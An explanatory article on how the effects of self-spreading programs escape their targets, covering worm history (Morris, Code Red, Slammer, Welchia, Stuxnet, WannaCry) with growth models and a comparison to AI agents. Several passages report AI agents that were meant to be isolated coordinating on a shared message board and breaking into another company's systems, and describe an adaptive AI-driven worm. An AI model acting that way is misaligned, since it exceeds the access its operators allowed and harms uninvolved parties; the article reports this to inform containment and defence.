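# Containing the Spread of Effects from Autonomous Agents Beyond Their Targets

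## Targets, spread and effects: the basic ideas

A program that spreads to thousands of computers may harm only one site or every machine it reaches. Stuxnet, which broke centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium plant, also infected computers in Indonesia, India and the United States but destroyed nothing there. NotPetya spread from Ukraine in 2017 and encrypted hard drives around the world. Containment is the problem of keeping a program's effects where its makers intended them. Computer scientists have worked on it since 1988, when a self-copying program first disrupted the early internet. It matters to lawyers because the law of war forbids attacks whose effects nobody can limit, and in 2026 it became a practical problem for companies that run AI agents.

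The *target* is the system or task that the people who released a program meant it to act on. *Spread* is the arrival of the program, its copies or its instructions on further systems. An *effect* is any change that follows the program's arrival, either on the system it reached or on others that depend on that system. People usually describe an outbreak by the number of machines infected, which measures spread but not effects. Stuxnet infected many machines outside Natanz but changed almost nothing on them, while a program that never leaves the first machine can stop work in a hundred offices if they all depend on that machine.

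A *worm* is a program that copies itself from computer to computer without a person's help. In *A Taxonomy of Computer Worms*, Weaver, Paxson and colleagues (2003) distinguish worms from viruses, which attach themselves to files and need a user to act before they can spread, though they concede that the line isn't sharp. The *payload* is the part of a malicious program that does the damage, as distinct from the part that spreads it. Either part can fail without the other. Weaver and colleagues point out that a bug in the spreading part usually leaves a worm stuck where it started, while a worm with a broken payload spreads as well as before.

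### Agents, with and without AI

An *agent* is a program that pursues a goal through its own chain of actions, without a person approving each one. By this definition, a worm is a very simple agent. An *AI agent* is an agent in which an AI model picks the actions, and published definitions tend to cover only these. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, defines an AI agent as a system that senses its surroundings and acts on them somewhat independently, uses tools when a goal requires them, and adjusts as its input changes. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of systems already in use, applies a more practical test, which excludes ordinary worms. A system must do most tasks independently, which in practice means that it can write to a computer and choose its own tools.

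A setting can determine whether a person approves each step. Claude Code, a programming tool from the AI company Anthropic, has modes ranging from full autonomy to user approval of every tool use, according to *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of how engineers build such systems. When every tool use needs approval, the same software is no longer an agent in the sense above. That result is slightly odd, but the definition rightly depends on whether anybody sees an action before it happens.

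The model inside an AI agent learns patterns from large amounts of data, whereas an ordinary program follows instructions that someone wrote by hand. During training, developers can give the model a reward (positive feedback) for outputs they want and a penalty for outputs they don't. They then add software that gives it tools, such as web access, and lets it plan and work towards a goal, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains.

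Reward matters for containment because it covers only what the developers thought to score. If they score only the finished task, an agent that wrecks a stranger's server while doing it gets the same reward as one that leaves the server alone. Some researchers want to fix this by penalizing an agent for the changes it causes in the world. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) reviews the many versions of this idea.

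A more familiar safeguard is the *sandbox*, an isolated computing environment meant to keep a program's actions from affecting anything outside it. In OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the sandboxes are virtual computers in the cloud that carry out the actions a model calls for, such as editing a slide presentation. They restrict what code the model can run and whether its actions can affect the outside world. The isolation is rarely total, because an agent without files or software can't do much work. Whoever sets up a sandbox therefore has to decide how much of the outside world the agent can reach. OpenAI, for example, let agents in some of its sandboxes fetch software packages from a shared internal service.

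### Three routes past a target

The best-known way for effects to spread beyond a target is copying. Mint planted in one corner of a garden soon comes up in the neighbour's lawn, because each new shoot can do everything the old one could. A worm does the same on a network. Once released, it can grow without further action by its author, at a pace that depends heavily on conditions the author didn't create. Weaver and colleagues note that a worm that searches the network for new machines spreads at a rate proportional to the number of vulnerable machines.

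An agent can recruit others without copying itself. Suppose one driver hears a rumour of a petrol shortage and fills three cans. Other drivers see the queue and join it, and by evening the pumps are dry. Those drivers were already on the road, and the first driver changed only what they did next. An AI agent can influence other AI agents in the same way through a message or a shared file. This happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated but found a common message board. About 700 of those agents joined the attack. OpenAI had started them itself for its own tests, so a search for copies that agents had made of themselves would have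 missed the recruitment.

Through dependence, an effect can reach others without anything travelling to them from the target. A plumber shuts a valve to mend one kitchen tap, and the flat upstairs loses its water because both flats draw on the same pipe. Similarly, an attack on a foreign ministry's mail server might also cut off the health ministry because it uses the same machine. The attacker can identify the server exactly and hit only that server without knowing who else relies on it.

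Dependence between systems may matter more when the attack is made with software than when it is made with bombs. *Technology, Policy, Law, and Ethics of U.S. Cyberattack Capabilities* (2009), a US National Academies report, judges that direct effects usually matter more in a physical attack and indirect effects usually matter more in a cyberattack. The direct damage from a cyberattack is often quick to reverse, whereas a bombed building takes a long time to rebuild. The report's comparison is a general judgement, not a measurement, but it fits how computers rely on one another. A machine that is partly working can even cause more trouble than one that has stopped, because other systems may have a fallback for a lost connection but no way to notice that the data they receive is wrong or late.

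A program can affect others by several routes at once. The 2003 worm Blaster spread by copying itself, but it also affected the signalling network of the American railway CSX and interfered with check-in at Air Canada. A traveller stuck at the airport had no infected computer to patch. It helps to distinguish these routes because a repair that closes one may do nothing about the others.

### Four questions for every case

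Worms and AI agents differ so much in their workings that a comparison needs some common frame. Four questions supply it:

1. What could the program reach?
2. What did it do there?
3. What would stop it?
4. Who could have foreseen it?

Reach means everything that was open to the program, and a count of victims can be a poor guide to it. Code Red, a 2001 worm that infected web servers running Microsoft's IIS software, got into about 360,000 of an estimated 10 million machines that ran IIS, or under 4 per cent. Weaver and colleagues cite evidence that these may have been essentially all the vulnerable machines reachable from the public internet. If so, Code Red levelled off because it had run out of machines to infect, and the low percentage is not a sign that it stayed within bounds.

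The program's effects include what its payload did, the load the program put on machines and networks just by being there, and the trouble this load caused for anyone who depended on them.

A program might stop because it has a *built-in limit*, which is a condition written into it that restricts where, when or how far it spreads or acts. It might also stop because somebody else put up a defence, such as a patch or a sandbox, or because it ran out of machines to infect, as seems to have happened with Code Red. Its author deserves credit for containing it if a built-in limit worked, but not if it ran out of machines, even if infections level off in the same way.

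Foresight is the hardest of the four to judge because it depends on what particular people knew at the time. A program's author can know its code thoroughly but know very little about the networks it will reach. Monitoring after release has limits, since people can't monitor connections they don't know about. The operator of a shared service, who knows which customers rely on it, is sometimes better placed to foresee problems than the program's author.

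### Why intention doesn't settle the matter

The four questions leave out what the program's author wanted. Intention matters for blame and punishment, but it is a poor guide to how much harm a program will do.

A worm can do harm just by copying itself. Weaver and colleagues found that by far the most common payload was no payload at all, or one that didn't work. Such worms could still have significant effects through the traffic they generated and the load they put on each machine. The researchers cite the Morris worm of 1988, which people generally describe as an experiment or a prank, and Slammer, a worm of 2003.

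An AI agent may cause harm that no human intended. The people who started the agents involved in the July 2026 intrusion wanted test results, and OpenAI described the intrusion as evidence that agents can now take "dangerous actions that no human directed".

Intentions do shape design. Stuxnet's makers needed it to stay hidden, so they had a strong motive to keep it from breaking things elsewhere, and they worked hard to prevent that. But their care took effect through the conditions in the code and detailed knowledge of the target. Someone with equally good motives but less knowledge, or with a bug in the code meant to restrain the program, would have had a different outcome.

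### Worms as evidence about AI agents

Worms are useful evidence mainly because researchers measured their spread. For Code Red, researchers estimated how many machines it infected and how long it took to reach them, roughly 12 hours. Outsiders could observe worms of this type because the worms search for new machines by contacting large numbers of addresses, which looks very unlike normal traffic. Far fewer cases show how AI agents behave beyond their targets, and what is known about this from the July 2026 intrusion comes largely from records that OpenAI itself held.

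The evidence from worms is also biased, however. Noisy worms are easier to count than quiet ones. As Weaver and colleagues observe, a worm that moves only between machines already in regular contact may look normal from any single point on the network. Worms that failed in their first hour also left little to study. Researchers can therefore learn from this history how far a worm may spread once it takes hold, but hardly anything about how often a released program escapes its author's control.

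The main difference between a traditional computer worm and an AI agent is that the worm follows fixed instructions while the agent chooses its steps. Traditional worms such as WannaCry exploited weaknesses that were settled in advance, so patching those weaknesses could halt them. The AI-driven worm that Guan, Blanchard and colleagues built for the experiments in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) works out a separate approach to each machine it meets, so no single patch can stop a program like it. Inspecting its code beforehand also could not show how far it would spread, because that depends partly on what the model comes up with when it reaches each machine.

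Not every difference between a worm and an AI agent makes the agent more dangerous. Slammer was small enough to fit in one packet of network data, while an AI agent needs a running model, on a machine it has taken over or elsewhere, which takes far more computing power. An AI agent might also recognise that it has strayed from its target and stop, which a worm can do only if its author wrote in the check. Whether AI agents do stop has to be tested by experiment, because evidence from worms can't answer the question. Code Red's 12 hours also isn't a forecast for an AI agent. The lessons that carry over best are about the surrounding systems: how many share a weakness, and how many others depend on them.

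## Why self-copying programs outgrow their authors' control

### How copying becomes growth

The person who releases a worm usually starts it on one machine or a handful. Every infected machine then looks for others to infect, so the number of new infections each hour depends on how many machines are already infected. If the number of infected machines doubles every hour, one becomes about a thousand after ten hours and about a million after twenty, provided that many vulnerable machines exist. Anyone who checks after ten hours sees only about a tenth of one per cent of the machines that will be infected after twenty, and could easily conclude that little is happening.

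Doubling can't go on for ever, because the vulnerable machines run out. Moore, Shannon and colleagues, in *Internet Quarantine*, describe this with an equation from the study of infectious disease. Slightly rearranged, it is:

dI/dt = bI(1 − I/N)

*I* is the number of infected machines, and dI/dt is the rate at which that number rises. *N* is the number of machines vulnerable to the worm, infected or not. The contact rate, *b*, is the average number of vulnerable machines that one infected machine reaches per unit of time. The bracket is the share of vulnerable machines not yet infected. The equation includes it because contact with an already infected machine adds nothing to *I*.

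Early in an outbreak, the bracketed term is almost exactly one, and the number of infected machines doubles every 0.69/*b* units of time. Growth is fastest when half the vulnerable machines are infected. After that, most contacts reach machines that are already infected, and the curve flattens into the S shape called logistic.

The worm's author sets only part of *b*. For a worm that picks internet addresses at random, the contact rate is the number of addresses it tries per second multiplied by the share of all addresses that belong to vulnerable machines. The author programs the first number, but the second depends on how many other people installed the vulnerable software and didn't patch it. Chance in the first few contacts also affects how fast the worm spreads. Moore and colleagues simulated a worm like Code Red 100 times. After four hours, it had infected 55 per cent of the vulnerable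 machines on average, but at least 80 per cent in the five fastest runs.

The equation assumes that an infected machine stays infected. In practice people switch machines off or clean them, so whether an outbreak grows depends on the worm's *reproduction number*, the average number of new machines that one infected machine infects before it stops spreading the worm. If every ten infected machines infect eight more, those eight infect about six and the outbreak fades, but if every ten infect twelve, it grows. Sellke, Shroff and Bagchi show in *Modeling and Automated Containment of Worms* that a randomly searching worm is certain to die out only if each infected machine infects, on average, no more than one other. If the average is higher, the worm may still die out by chance in its first few generations.

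### The Morris worm

On the evening of 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year doctoral student at Cornell University, released a worm from a computer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The internet then connected about 60,000 computers, many of them at universities and government laboratories. According to *United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit's ruling on his criminal appeal, he wanted to show how poor computer network security was. He designed the worm to spread widely without drawing attention and to use little computing time.

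In *The Internet Worm Incident*, Spafford (1991), a computer scientist at Purdue University who helped fight the worm, is more cautious about Morris's motive. He wrote before Morris had explained himself and thought that people who called the worm a harmless experiment were guessing. The code contained nothing designed to damage a system, but it also contained nothing to halt the spread, and Spafford thought it unlikely that Morris had meant the worm to stay small.

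Morris limited how many copies of the worm could run on each machine, but not how many machines it could infect. Several copies on one computer would slow it down and reveal the worm, so each new copy was supposed to check whether another was already there. Morris worried that administrators would protect their machines by faking a "yes", so he made the worm ignore that answer one time in seven.

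Accounts of this rule differ. According to the court, the worm copied itself onto a machine every seventh time it received a "yes". Spafford, working from the reconstructed code, found that one copy in seven, chosen at random, never checked for others and so became "immortal". His account is probably more accurate. In both accounts, about one repeat infection in seven persisted, and Spafford considers this the likely main cause of the overloading.

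The one-in-seven rule might have been strict if repeat infections had been rare, but the number of attempts on each machine rose with the number of copies running elsewhere. Spafford's chronology includes a machine at the University of Chicago that logged over 225 attempts from Cornell between midnight and 7.30 in the morning. If every attempt had succeeded, the rule would have let about 32 extra copies remain.

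The fault is easier to see in the growth equation if *I* counts copies instead of machines. Morris's exception weakened the equation's only limit on growth. Growth would otherwise stop once every vulnerable machine had a copy, but one contact in seven still produces a lasting copy after that point, so the copies keep multiplying at a seventh of the original rate. This is a simplification, because an overloaded machine also slows the copies running on it.

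The check had other defects. A copy that lost out to another kept running until it had done a good part of its work. The check could also fail on a heavily loaded machine, leaving both copies running, so the limit was least reliable where copies had already piled up. Morris had also thought of shutdowns as a safeguard, because shutting down a computer would kill the worm and people typically did that every week or two. But computers were reinfected far too quickly for this to help.

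Seeley's *A Tour of the Worm* describes how the worm overwhelmed the main computer science machine at the University of Utah. The worm arrived at 8.49 p.m. Pacific time, when the machine's load, the average number of jobs waiting to run, was normally between 0.5 and 2. The load was 5 by 9.21 and 16 by 10.01, and at 10.06 the machine hit its maximum of 100 running processes and became unusable. An administrator killed the copies at 10.20, but 21 minutes later reinfection had pushed the load to 27, and he shut the machine down.

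Morris soon saw that the worm was multiplying much faster than he had expected and contacted a friend at Harvard. At 3:34 a.m. Eastern time, some ten hours after the release, the friend posted an anonymous warning with brief instructions for stopping it. By then one of the machines that relayed mail had gone offline as a precaution. The message took well over 24 hours to get through according to Spafford, and almost two days according to Seeley. Spafford himself missed an earlier warning from Berkeley because the computers at Purdue were too overloaded for him to read his mail. He mistook the problem for a recurring hardware fault and asked for a restart.

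#### How many machines?

The commonly repeated figure of 6,000 infected computers, a tenth of the internet, rests on very little evidence. The US General Accounting Office's *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989) traces it to somebody at MIT who estimated that the worm had infected 10 per cent of the machines there. Others then applied that percentage to the whole internet, which was unsound because the proportion of vulnerable machines differed between sites. A Harvard researcher who questioned users over the network put the total at between 1,000 and 3,000, and Spafford's estimate of less than 5 per cent also implies fewer than 3,000. The lower range looks more credible, though nobody made an official count.

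The costs are even less certain. The same Harvard researcher estimated them at between $100,000 and $10 million. GAO found no lasting damage to files, only lost computing time and many hours of staff work. Some of the losses involved machines that the worm never entered. At the research institute SRI, staff shut down more than 120 computers and found a third to a half of them infected.

A jury convicted Morris under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. His sentence was three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050. On appeal, he argued that prosecutors had to prove that he meant to block other people's use of their computers and cause a loss. The Second Circuit upheld the conviction in 1991, ruling that under this part of the Act prosecutors had to prove only that he intended the unauthorised access, so trying to keep the worm unobtrusive was no defence once it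 had caused damage.

### Code Red and Slammer

Nobody properly measured the Morris worm's growth as it spread. By 2001 researchers could measure worms better because they were monitoring large blocks of unused internet addresses. Legitimate programs have no reason to contact those addresses, so traffic there reveals a worm that searches at random.

The first version of Code Red, released on 12 July 2001, spread slowly because every copy worked through the same list of addresses and mostly reached machines that other copies had already tried. The second version appeared on 19 July and gave each copy a different list. Moore, Shannon and claffy report in *Code-Red* that the two were otherwise identical. The second version infected 359,104 machines in under 14 hours, at a peak of more than 2,000 a minute. The first had stayed small because of its author's mistake, not because of any limit on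 its spread, and correcting the mistake was enough to cause a worldwide outbreak.

The number of machines infected by Code Red doubled about every 37 minutes. Growth was already slowing when a preset cutoff stopped the spread at midnight, Universal Time. Moore and Shannon (2001), in *The Spread of the Code-Red Worm (CRv2)*, think the worm would have infected more machines without the cutoff. Code Red also made printers, routers and home modems crash or restart when it contacted them, even though it couldn't infect them.

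These numbers are much more reliable than those for 1988, but they count addresses rather than computers. One computer can use several addresses over a few weeks, and many computers can share one address. When Code Red resumed in August, the researchers saw about two million infected addresses over two weeks but never more than 143,000 active within the same ten minutes. The figure for 19 July is more reliable than the two-week total because it covers a single day.

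Code Red also shows how far above the threshold an outbreak can be. Sellke and colleagues calculated that its reproduction number would have fallen to one if each infected machine had stopped after about 11,930 attempts. Moore and colleagues observed roughly 11 attempts a second, so owners would have had to clean each machine within about 18 minutes of infection, on average.

The Slammer worm, also called Sapphire, began to spread shortly before 05:30 Universal Time on 25 January 2003. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, estimate that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds in the first minute, give or take a second, compared with about every 37 minutes for the Code Red worm. They recorded 74,856 infected addresses in the first half hour and regard this as a minimum, because a flaw in how the worm chose addresses hid some copies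 from their monitors.

If the worm started on one machine and doubled every 8.5 seconds, it would reach 65,536 machines after 16 doublings, or 136 seconds, and 75,000 soon after. It would have infected only 256 machines in the first 68 seconds, so nearly all the growth would come in the next 68.

Slammer spread more slowly than steady doubling would predict. Moore and colleagues report that it infected more than 90 per cent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. Most of the delay came from congestion, because each infected machine sent out copies as fast as its connection allowed and the copies soon competed for the same connections. The shrinking number of machines left to infect explains little of it. The logistic equation allows for that effect, and with the same doubling time and 75,000 vulnerable machines it gives 90 per cent after about two and three-quarter minutes. Early on, an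 infected machine made about 4,000 attempts a second on average. At that rate, 75,000 machines would have made 300 million attempts a second, but the actual total levelled off after about three minutes at just over 55 million, and some networks failed altogether under the load.

Both timings are rough, though not by enough to have given anyone time to intervene. The researchers think most of the machines fell in the first few minutes, so ten minutes is an outer bound, and their best record of the early spread broke off after 2 minutes and 40 seconds. They also equate the 8.5-second doubling time with about seven new infections a minute from each infected machine, but in the continuous equation that rate gives a doubling time of about six seconds.

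Slammer had no malicious payload, so its damage came from network congestion, which also slowed the worm. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) mentions cancelled flights, failures in part of Bank of America's cash machine network, and trouble with the data-entry terminals of an emergency call centre in Bellevue, Washington.

### Welchia, a worm meant to help

On 11 August 2003, a worm called Blaster began to spread through a weakness in Microsoft Windows. A week later, somebody released a second worm, Welchia (also known as Nachi), to clean up after it. Welchia exploited the same weakness. It deleted Blaster from the machines it reached, downloaded and installed Microsoft's patch, and restarted the computer. It was designed to remove itself once the machine's clock reached 2004.

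Welchia's payload did what a careful administrator would have done, whatever else its author wanted. But the program still caused serious disruption, because its search for more machines flooded networks with traffic. It congested the US Navy Marine Corps Intranet. In September 2003, an infection at the US State Department caused an outage of several hours in the system that consular staff used to check visa applicants against watch lists.

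There is a real argument for a worm that installs a patch uninvited, because it would protect many machines whose owners would otherwise leave them open for weeks. Owners are slow to patch, even after an attack. When Moore and colleagues surveyed machines that Code Red had infected, the patched share rose by only about 1.5 percentage points a day in late July 2001, despite heavy news coverage. It jumped from 32 to 64 per cent only after Code Red became active again on 1 August.

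But the patch benefits the machine that receives it, while the traffic burdens everyone on the same network. Welchia turned each computer it patched into another source of traffic, which patching by hand does not do. The growth equation has no term for the payload, so a beneficial payload does not lower *b*. A good purpose may even raise *b*, because a worm meant to overtake another has to spread quickly. Slower copying would have put less load on the networks but given Blaster more time to spread.

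The people responsible for each machine also had no say in whether Welchia patched and restarted it. An unplanned restart might be trivial on a home computer but disruptive on one handling orders or monitoring equipment. The author could test the patch on a few machines but could not know what all the others were doing when Welchia restarted them.

### Why errors grow and corrections come late

An ordinary program's mistake reaches a new machine only when somebody installs the program, but a worm copies itself, and every copy carries any mistake in the code that limits its spread. A stricter limit delays the damage, but perhaps by less than the author expects. If Morris had allowed one repeat infection in seventy instead of one in seven, each machine would at first have collected a tenth as many extra copies. While the worm was still doubling, though, it would have made up that difference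 in a little over three doublings.

Morris also could not have tuned the number well beforehand. The right setting depended on how often copies would reach the same machine, which depended on the layout of a network that nobody had mapped for this purpose. A trial on a few campus computers would have produced few repeat infections, so the rule would have looked adequate.

Morris couldn't correct the worm after its release either, because he had no way to send the copies a new setting or an order to stop. The worm did contain a routine apparently meant to contact a machine at Berkeley after roughly one infection in fifteen, but a bug kept it from sending anything. Spafford thinks the routine may have been a way to monitor progress or a decoy. Morris's remaining option was to ask other people, over the network the worm had disrupted, to kill it.

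People responding to an outbreak need time to notice the problem, diagnose it, agree on a remedy and apply it. Moore and colleagues note that designing and testing a software patch usually takes days, and that during the Code Red outbreak it took sixteen days for most of the affected machines to be fixed. Having a patch ready in advance isn't enough, since Slammer spread about six months after Microsoft published a patch for the weakness it exploited.

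The harm done by a delay depends on the worm's doubling time. If administrators need an hour to respond, a worm that doubles every 37 minutes will be about three times as large when they begin, but most of the vulnerable machines may still be uninfected. For Slammer, an hour was more than 400 doubling times, and it needed only about 16 to infect almost all the machines it could. Many sites started blocking its traffic within the hour, which was fast given that it was early Saturday morning in Europe and late Friday night in the United States. The blocks relieved the congestion but did not limit the number of infected machines because, as Moore and colleagues found, even the earliest came long after Slammer had finished most of its spread.

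On the figures that Sellke and colleagues use, bringing Slammer's reproduction number down to one required each infected machine to stop after about 35,800 infection attempts. At 4,000 attempts a second, a machine reached that number in nine seconds. Nobody, including the worm's author, could have found and disconnected each machine that quickly. Any limit on Slammer would have had to be in the program, and working, when it was released.

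## Limits written into malware: Stuxnet, WannaCry and NotPetya

Stuxnet's developers limited how it could travel, what equipment it would damage and how long it could spread. WannaCry, which encrypted files around the world in May 2017, had a check that worked as an off switch, although its developers probably never meant it as one. NotPetya followed in June 2017, and almost nothing limited it except its starting point in Ukraine.

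A limit on malware's spread can fail while a limit on its effects holds, and vice versa. The limit on effects usually matters more to bystanders.

### Stuxnet

VirusBlokAda, a Belarusian antivirus company, reported Stuxnet on 17 June 2010, at least a year after the worm began circulating. Its makers, according to most accounts the United States and Israel, wanted to break the centrifuges that enriched uranium at Natanz. The payload did this by altering the plant's industrial controllers, the small computers that run machinery.

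Stuxnet interfered with a controller only if the surrounding equipment matched what its makers expected to find at the target. *Stuxnet 0.5*, by McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues, describes an early version that was in circulation by November 2007. It looked for centrifuges arranged in fifteen stages, with at most 164 to a group, which fits what was publicly known about Natanz. A dairy using controllers from the same manufacturer would therefore not have been affected. Once the malware found a match, it waited until the plant was running steadily, which took about a month in some cases.

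Stuxnet's limits on spread were looser. According to the security company Symantec, it travelled over local networks and on removable drives, so it didn't search the whole internet for victims as Code Red had. A copy on a USB stick deleted itself after infecting three computers. Later versions were supposed to stop spreading after 24 June 2012.

By 29 September 2010 Symantec had nevertheless counted about 100,000 infected computers, with internet addresses in more than 155 countries. About 60 per cent were in Iran, which leaves some 40,000 elsewhere. *Are Cyber Weapons Too Dangerous to Use?* (Rovner, 2017) gives the impression that all 100,000 were outside Iran, but Symantec's breakdown doesn't support that. The true total was probably higher than 100,000, because Symantec could see only computers that contacted the worm's control servers, and machines on isolated networks couldn't do so.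 New Iranian infections also stopped appearing in the data on 22 August, most likely because Iran had blocked the connections.

Each copy of Stuxnet carried a record of the computers infected before it, which let Symantec trace 12,000 infections back to ten initial infections at five organisations with a presence in Iran. The 12,000 infections involved 1,800 computer domains, so the worm had spread beyond those five organisations. Symantec thinks it got out through their work with partner organisations. A worm that spreads only through local networks and USB sticks can still spread widely if people from different companies share files.

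#### Why the limits on spread failed

The three-computer rule could not have contained the worm, because it limited how many computers each USB stick could infect but not how many sticks could carry the worm. If every stick infected three computers, and each of those computers passed the worm to one new stick, the tenth round alone would add about 59,000 infections. The worm's reproduction number also depended on all its routes combined, and the rule did not limit spread over local networks.

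The expiry date limited how long Stuxnet could spread, but not how many computers it could infect before then. Symantec counted 100,000 infected computers almost 21 months before that date. An expiry date also relies on each computer's clock, which may be wrong.

Stuxnet spread slowly. Growth from ten infections in June 2009 to 100,000 in September 2010 would mean a doubling about every five weeks, whereas Code Red doubled in well under an hour. This is only a rough average, since the ten starting infections were spread over eleven months. A slow worm normally gives people time to respond, but for the first year nobody outside the operation knew Stuxnet existed, so nobody cleaned it up.

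Stuxnet's makers gave up tighter limits that they had built into an early version. That version spread only through the files that engineers use to program industrial controllers, and it was due to stop spreading on 4 July 2009. On 22 June 2009, the makers compiled a successor with several more ways to spread. McDonald and colleagues take the changes as a sign that the early version had not fully achieved its purpose. The computers that controlled the centrifuges had no internet connection, so the worm had to reach them through people who carried files into the plant. Symantec suggests that the makers may have accepted infections elsewhere in order to reach the target.

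Isolation also made the malware hard to recall. The makers could send out updates, but these reached a closed network only if somebody carried an updated copy inside. The early version could keep infecting new machines until 4 July 2009, nearly six months after it stopped contacting its makers' servers on 11 January.

#### What it cost the bystanders

Stuxnet's limit on its effects largely held, and the only known destruction was at Natanz. But it also had smaller effects. McDonald and colleagues found that the early version was built to make infected computers crash and restart 20 days after installation, whether or not it found any centrifuges.

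Someone had to remove Stuxnet even from computers where its payload never ran. The usual advice after an intrusion is to wipe the disk and reinstall everything, whether or not anything looks damaged, because it is hard to be sure what the intruder changed. There seems to be no reliable figure for what this cost the owners of computers that Stuxnet infected but did not target. For illustration, if each of the 40,000 computers outside Iran took four hours to clean, the total would be 160,000 hours, or about 80 working years. That would cost far less than the damage from NotPetya, but the cost fell on people who had no connection to the uranium enrichment that Stuxnet targeted.

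The wider consequences were also modest. Rovner and the computer scientist Tyler Moore looked for changes in behaviour after Stuxnet and after Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance. They found that people kept going online in record numbers and that most governments kept cooperating with the United States on computer security. Rovner admits that the data were patchy.

Stuxnet's wide spread also gave other people access to its code. Unlike a bomb, which destroys itself when it goes off, Stuxnet left copies behind. Symantec collected 3,280 distinct samples, and a handful of researchers at private companies worked out what the code did. A later program called IRONGATE, evidently by different authors, appears to reuse some of Stuxnet's techniques. The expiry date stopped copies from infecting computers, but it did not stop people from studying them.

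### WannaCry

WannaCry combined a worm with ransomware, which encrypts files and demands payment to restore them. It began to spread on the morning of 12 May 2017, through a weakness in Windows for which Microsoft had published a patch two months earlier. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers had leaked the tool for exploiting that weakness, which allegedly came from the US National Security Agency (NSA).

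The worm had one limit on its spread. According to *WannaCry* (2017), an account by Kryptos Logic, the security company that ended up running the off switch, each copy stopped searching for new victims after 24 hours and resumed only if the computer restarted. That was far too long to contain the worm, which disrupted a few hundred thousand systems on its first day.

At the start of each infection, WannaCry tried to reach a particular web address and shut down if it got a response. Otherwise, it went on to encrypt files and attack other computers. Nobody had registered the address at first, so the program got no response.

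#### How a researcher stopped it

Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher who wrote under the name MalwareTech, registered the address. *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (MalwareTech, 2017) describes how he came back from lunch at about 2.30 p.m., obtained a sample, noticed the unregistered address and promptly registered it to track infections. At about 6.23 p.m. he asked an employee to check whether the worm might switch to other addresses. Five minutes later the employee reported that the registration had set off the encryption, which would have meant that Hutchins had made everything worse.

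Another researcher had just announced that registering the address had stopped WannaCry. Hutchins tested this by running the worm twice, once with the address reachable and once without. Only the second run encrypted his test machine, which confirmed the claim.

WannaCry's kill switch worked because all the copies used the same fixed address. Registering that address affected every copy that could connect to it, without anyone having to find the infected computers first. Morris had no comparable way to reach his worm in 1988.

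Hutchins doubts that the worm's developers meant the address as a kill switch. He thinks they wanted to frustrate researchers by making the worm shut down if the address answered, which was supposed to indicate an artificial test environment. Once the address existed, copies on real computers got an answer too and shut down. Mackenzie, in *WannaCry Aftershock*, a study for the security company Sophos, also finds this explanation more likely than a deliberate switch, though only the developers could confirm it. A deliberate switch would certainly have been a strange choice, because anyone could buy the address.

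Kryptos Logic, which employed Hutchins, objects to the story that he stopped WannaCry by accident. Registering such addresses was his job, and he had registered several thousand in the previous year. That explains why somebody found the address within hours, but the outcome was still lucky, because Hutchins had no idea what the registration would do, and for a few minutes he had good reason to fear that it had made the attack worse.

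Estimates of how much harm WannaCry's kill switch prevented vary widely. eWeek's *WannaCry Ransomware Kill Switch Triggered as Exploit Risk Remains* quotes an early statement from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that the switch had prevented over 100,000 potential infections. After two weeks, Kryptos Logic estimated that the worm had reached another two to three million systems without disrupting them. The larger figure is partly inference. The company, which had a commercial interest in the story, identified about 727,000 internet addresses as likely victims and reasoned that many of them stood for more than one computer. Still, both estimates imply that the worm kept reaching new machines after it had largely stopped harming them.

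#### Where the off switch didn't help

Registering the address did not decrypt files that WannaCry had already encrypted. The NCSC warned in its *Latest statement on international ransomware cyber attack* that existing infections could still spread inside networks and that more cases might come to light when people returned to work on Monday.

The off switch also worked only if a computer could reach the address. Get Safe Online, a British advice service, told administrators in published guidance not to block it, although they would normally block an address associated with malware. WannaCry also couldn't connect through a proxy, an intermediary that many organisations use for web traffic. Networks that used one needed a local substitute for the address, so the off switch might not have helped a well-defended organisation without extra work.

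Containing the worldwide outbreak then depended on a few people at Kryptos Logic keeping the address online. The company reports repeated attempts to overwhelm its servers with traffic, including one from Mirai, a large network of hijacked devices. If the servers had gone down during the first two days, new infections would have started encrypting files again.

Hutchins warned on 13 May that anyone could remove the off switch and release the worm again, and altered versions soon appeared. Sophos recorded 5.1 million attempts to infect its customers' computers in the last three months of 2018, only 40 of which involved the original WannaCry file. The 2,725 altered files that Mackenzie obtained accounted for nearly 98 per cent of the attempts, and all of them bypassed the off switch.

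All 2,725 files also had a damaged payload. Mackenzie ran a selection, including the ten most common, and none encrypted anything. One of these files, which researchers had seen two days after the original outbreak, caused 29 per cent of the detections. Because their files weren't encrypted, few owners had a reason to look for the infection. The damaged payload was luck too, since nobody seems to have broken it to protect people. A version that spread as freely and had a working payload would have been much worse.

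#### The harm to Britain's National Health Service

The National Health Service (NHS) was not a specific target of WannaCry. The 2017 *Investigation* by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog, found that the attack affected at least 80 of England's 236 NHS trusts, which run hospitals and other services. It locked 34 of them out of devices. The other 46 reported disruption but no infection, although a few turned out to have a small number of infected devices. WannaCry also infected 595 family doctors' practices.

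Most of the affected trusts were disrupted without being locked out of anything, and much of the harm came from their dependence on systems that had been shut down or disconnected. Some had shut down their email and other systems as a precaution because no central advice had reached them in time. Others couldn't get patient records or test results because they shared systems with an infected trust that had shut down, and some had disconnected from the network linking NHS sites.

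NHS England identified 6,912 cancelled appointments and estimated the total at 19,494, using the usual ratio of follow-up to first appointments. The cancellations included at least 139 urgent referrals for suspected cancer. Five hospital trusts had to send emergency patients elsewhere. NHS organisations reported no harm to patients, and none paid the ransom, as far as the authorities know.

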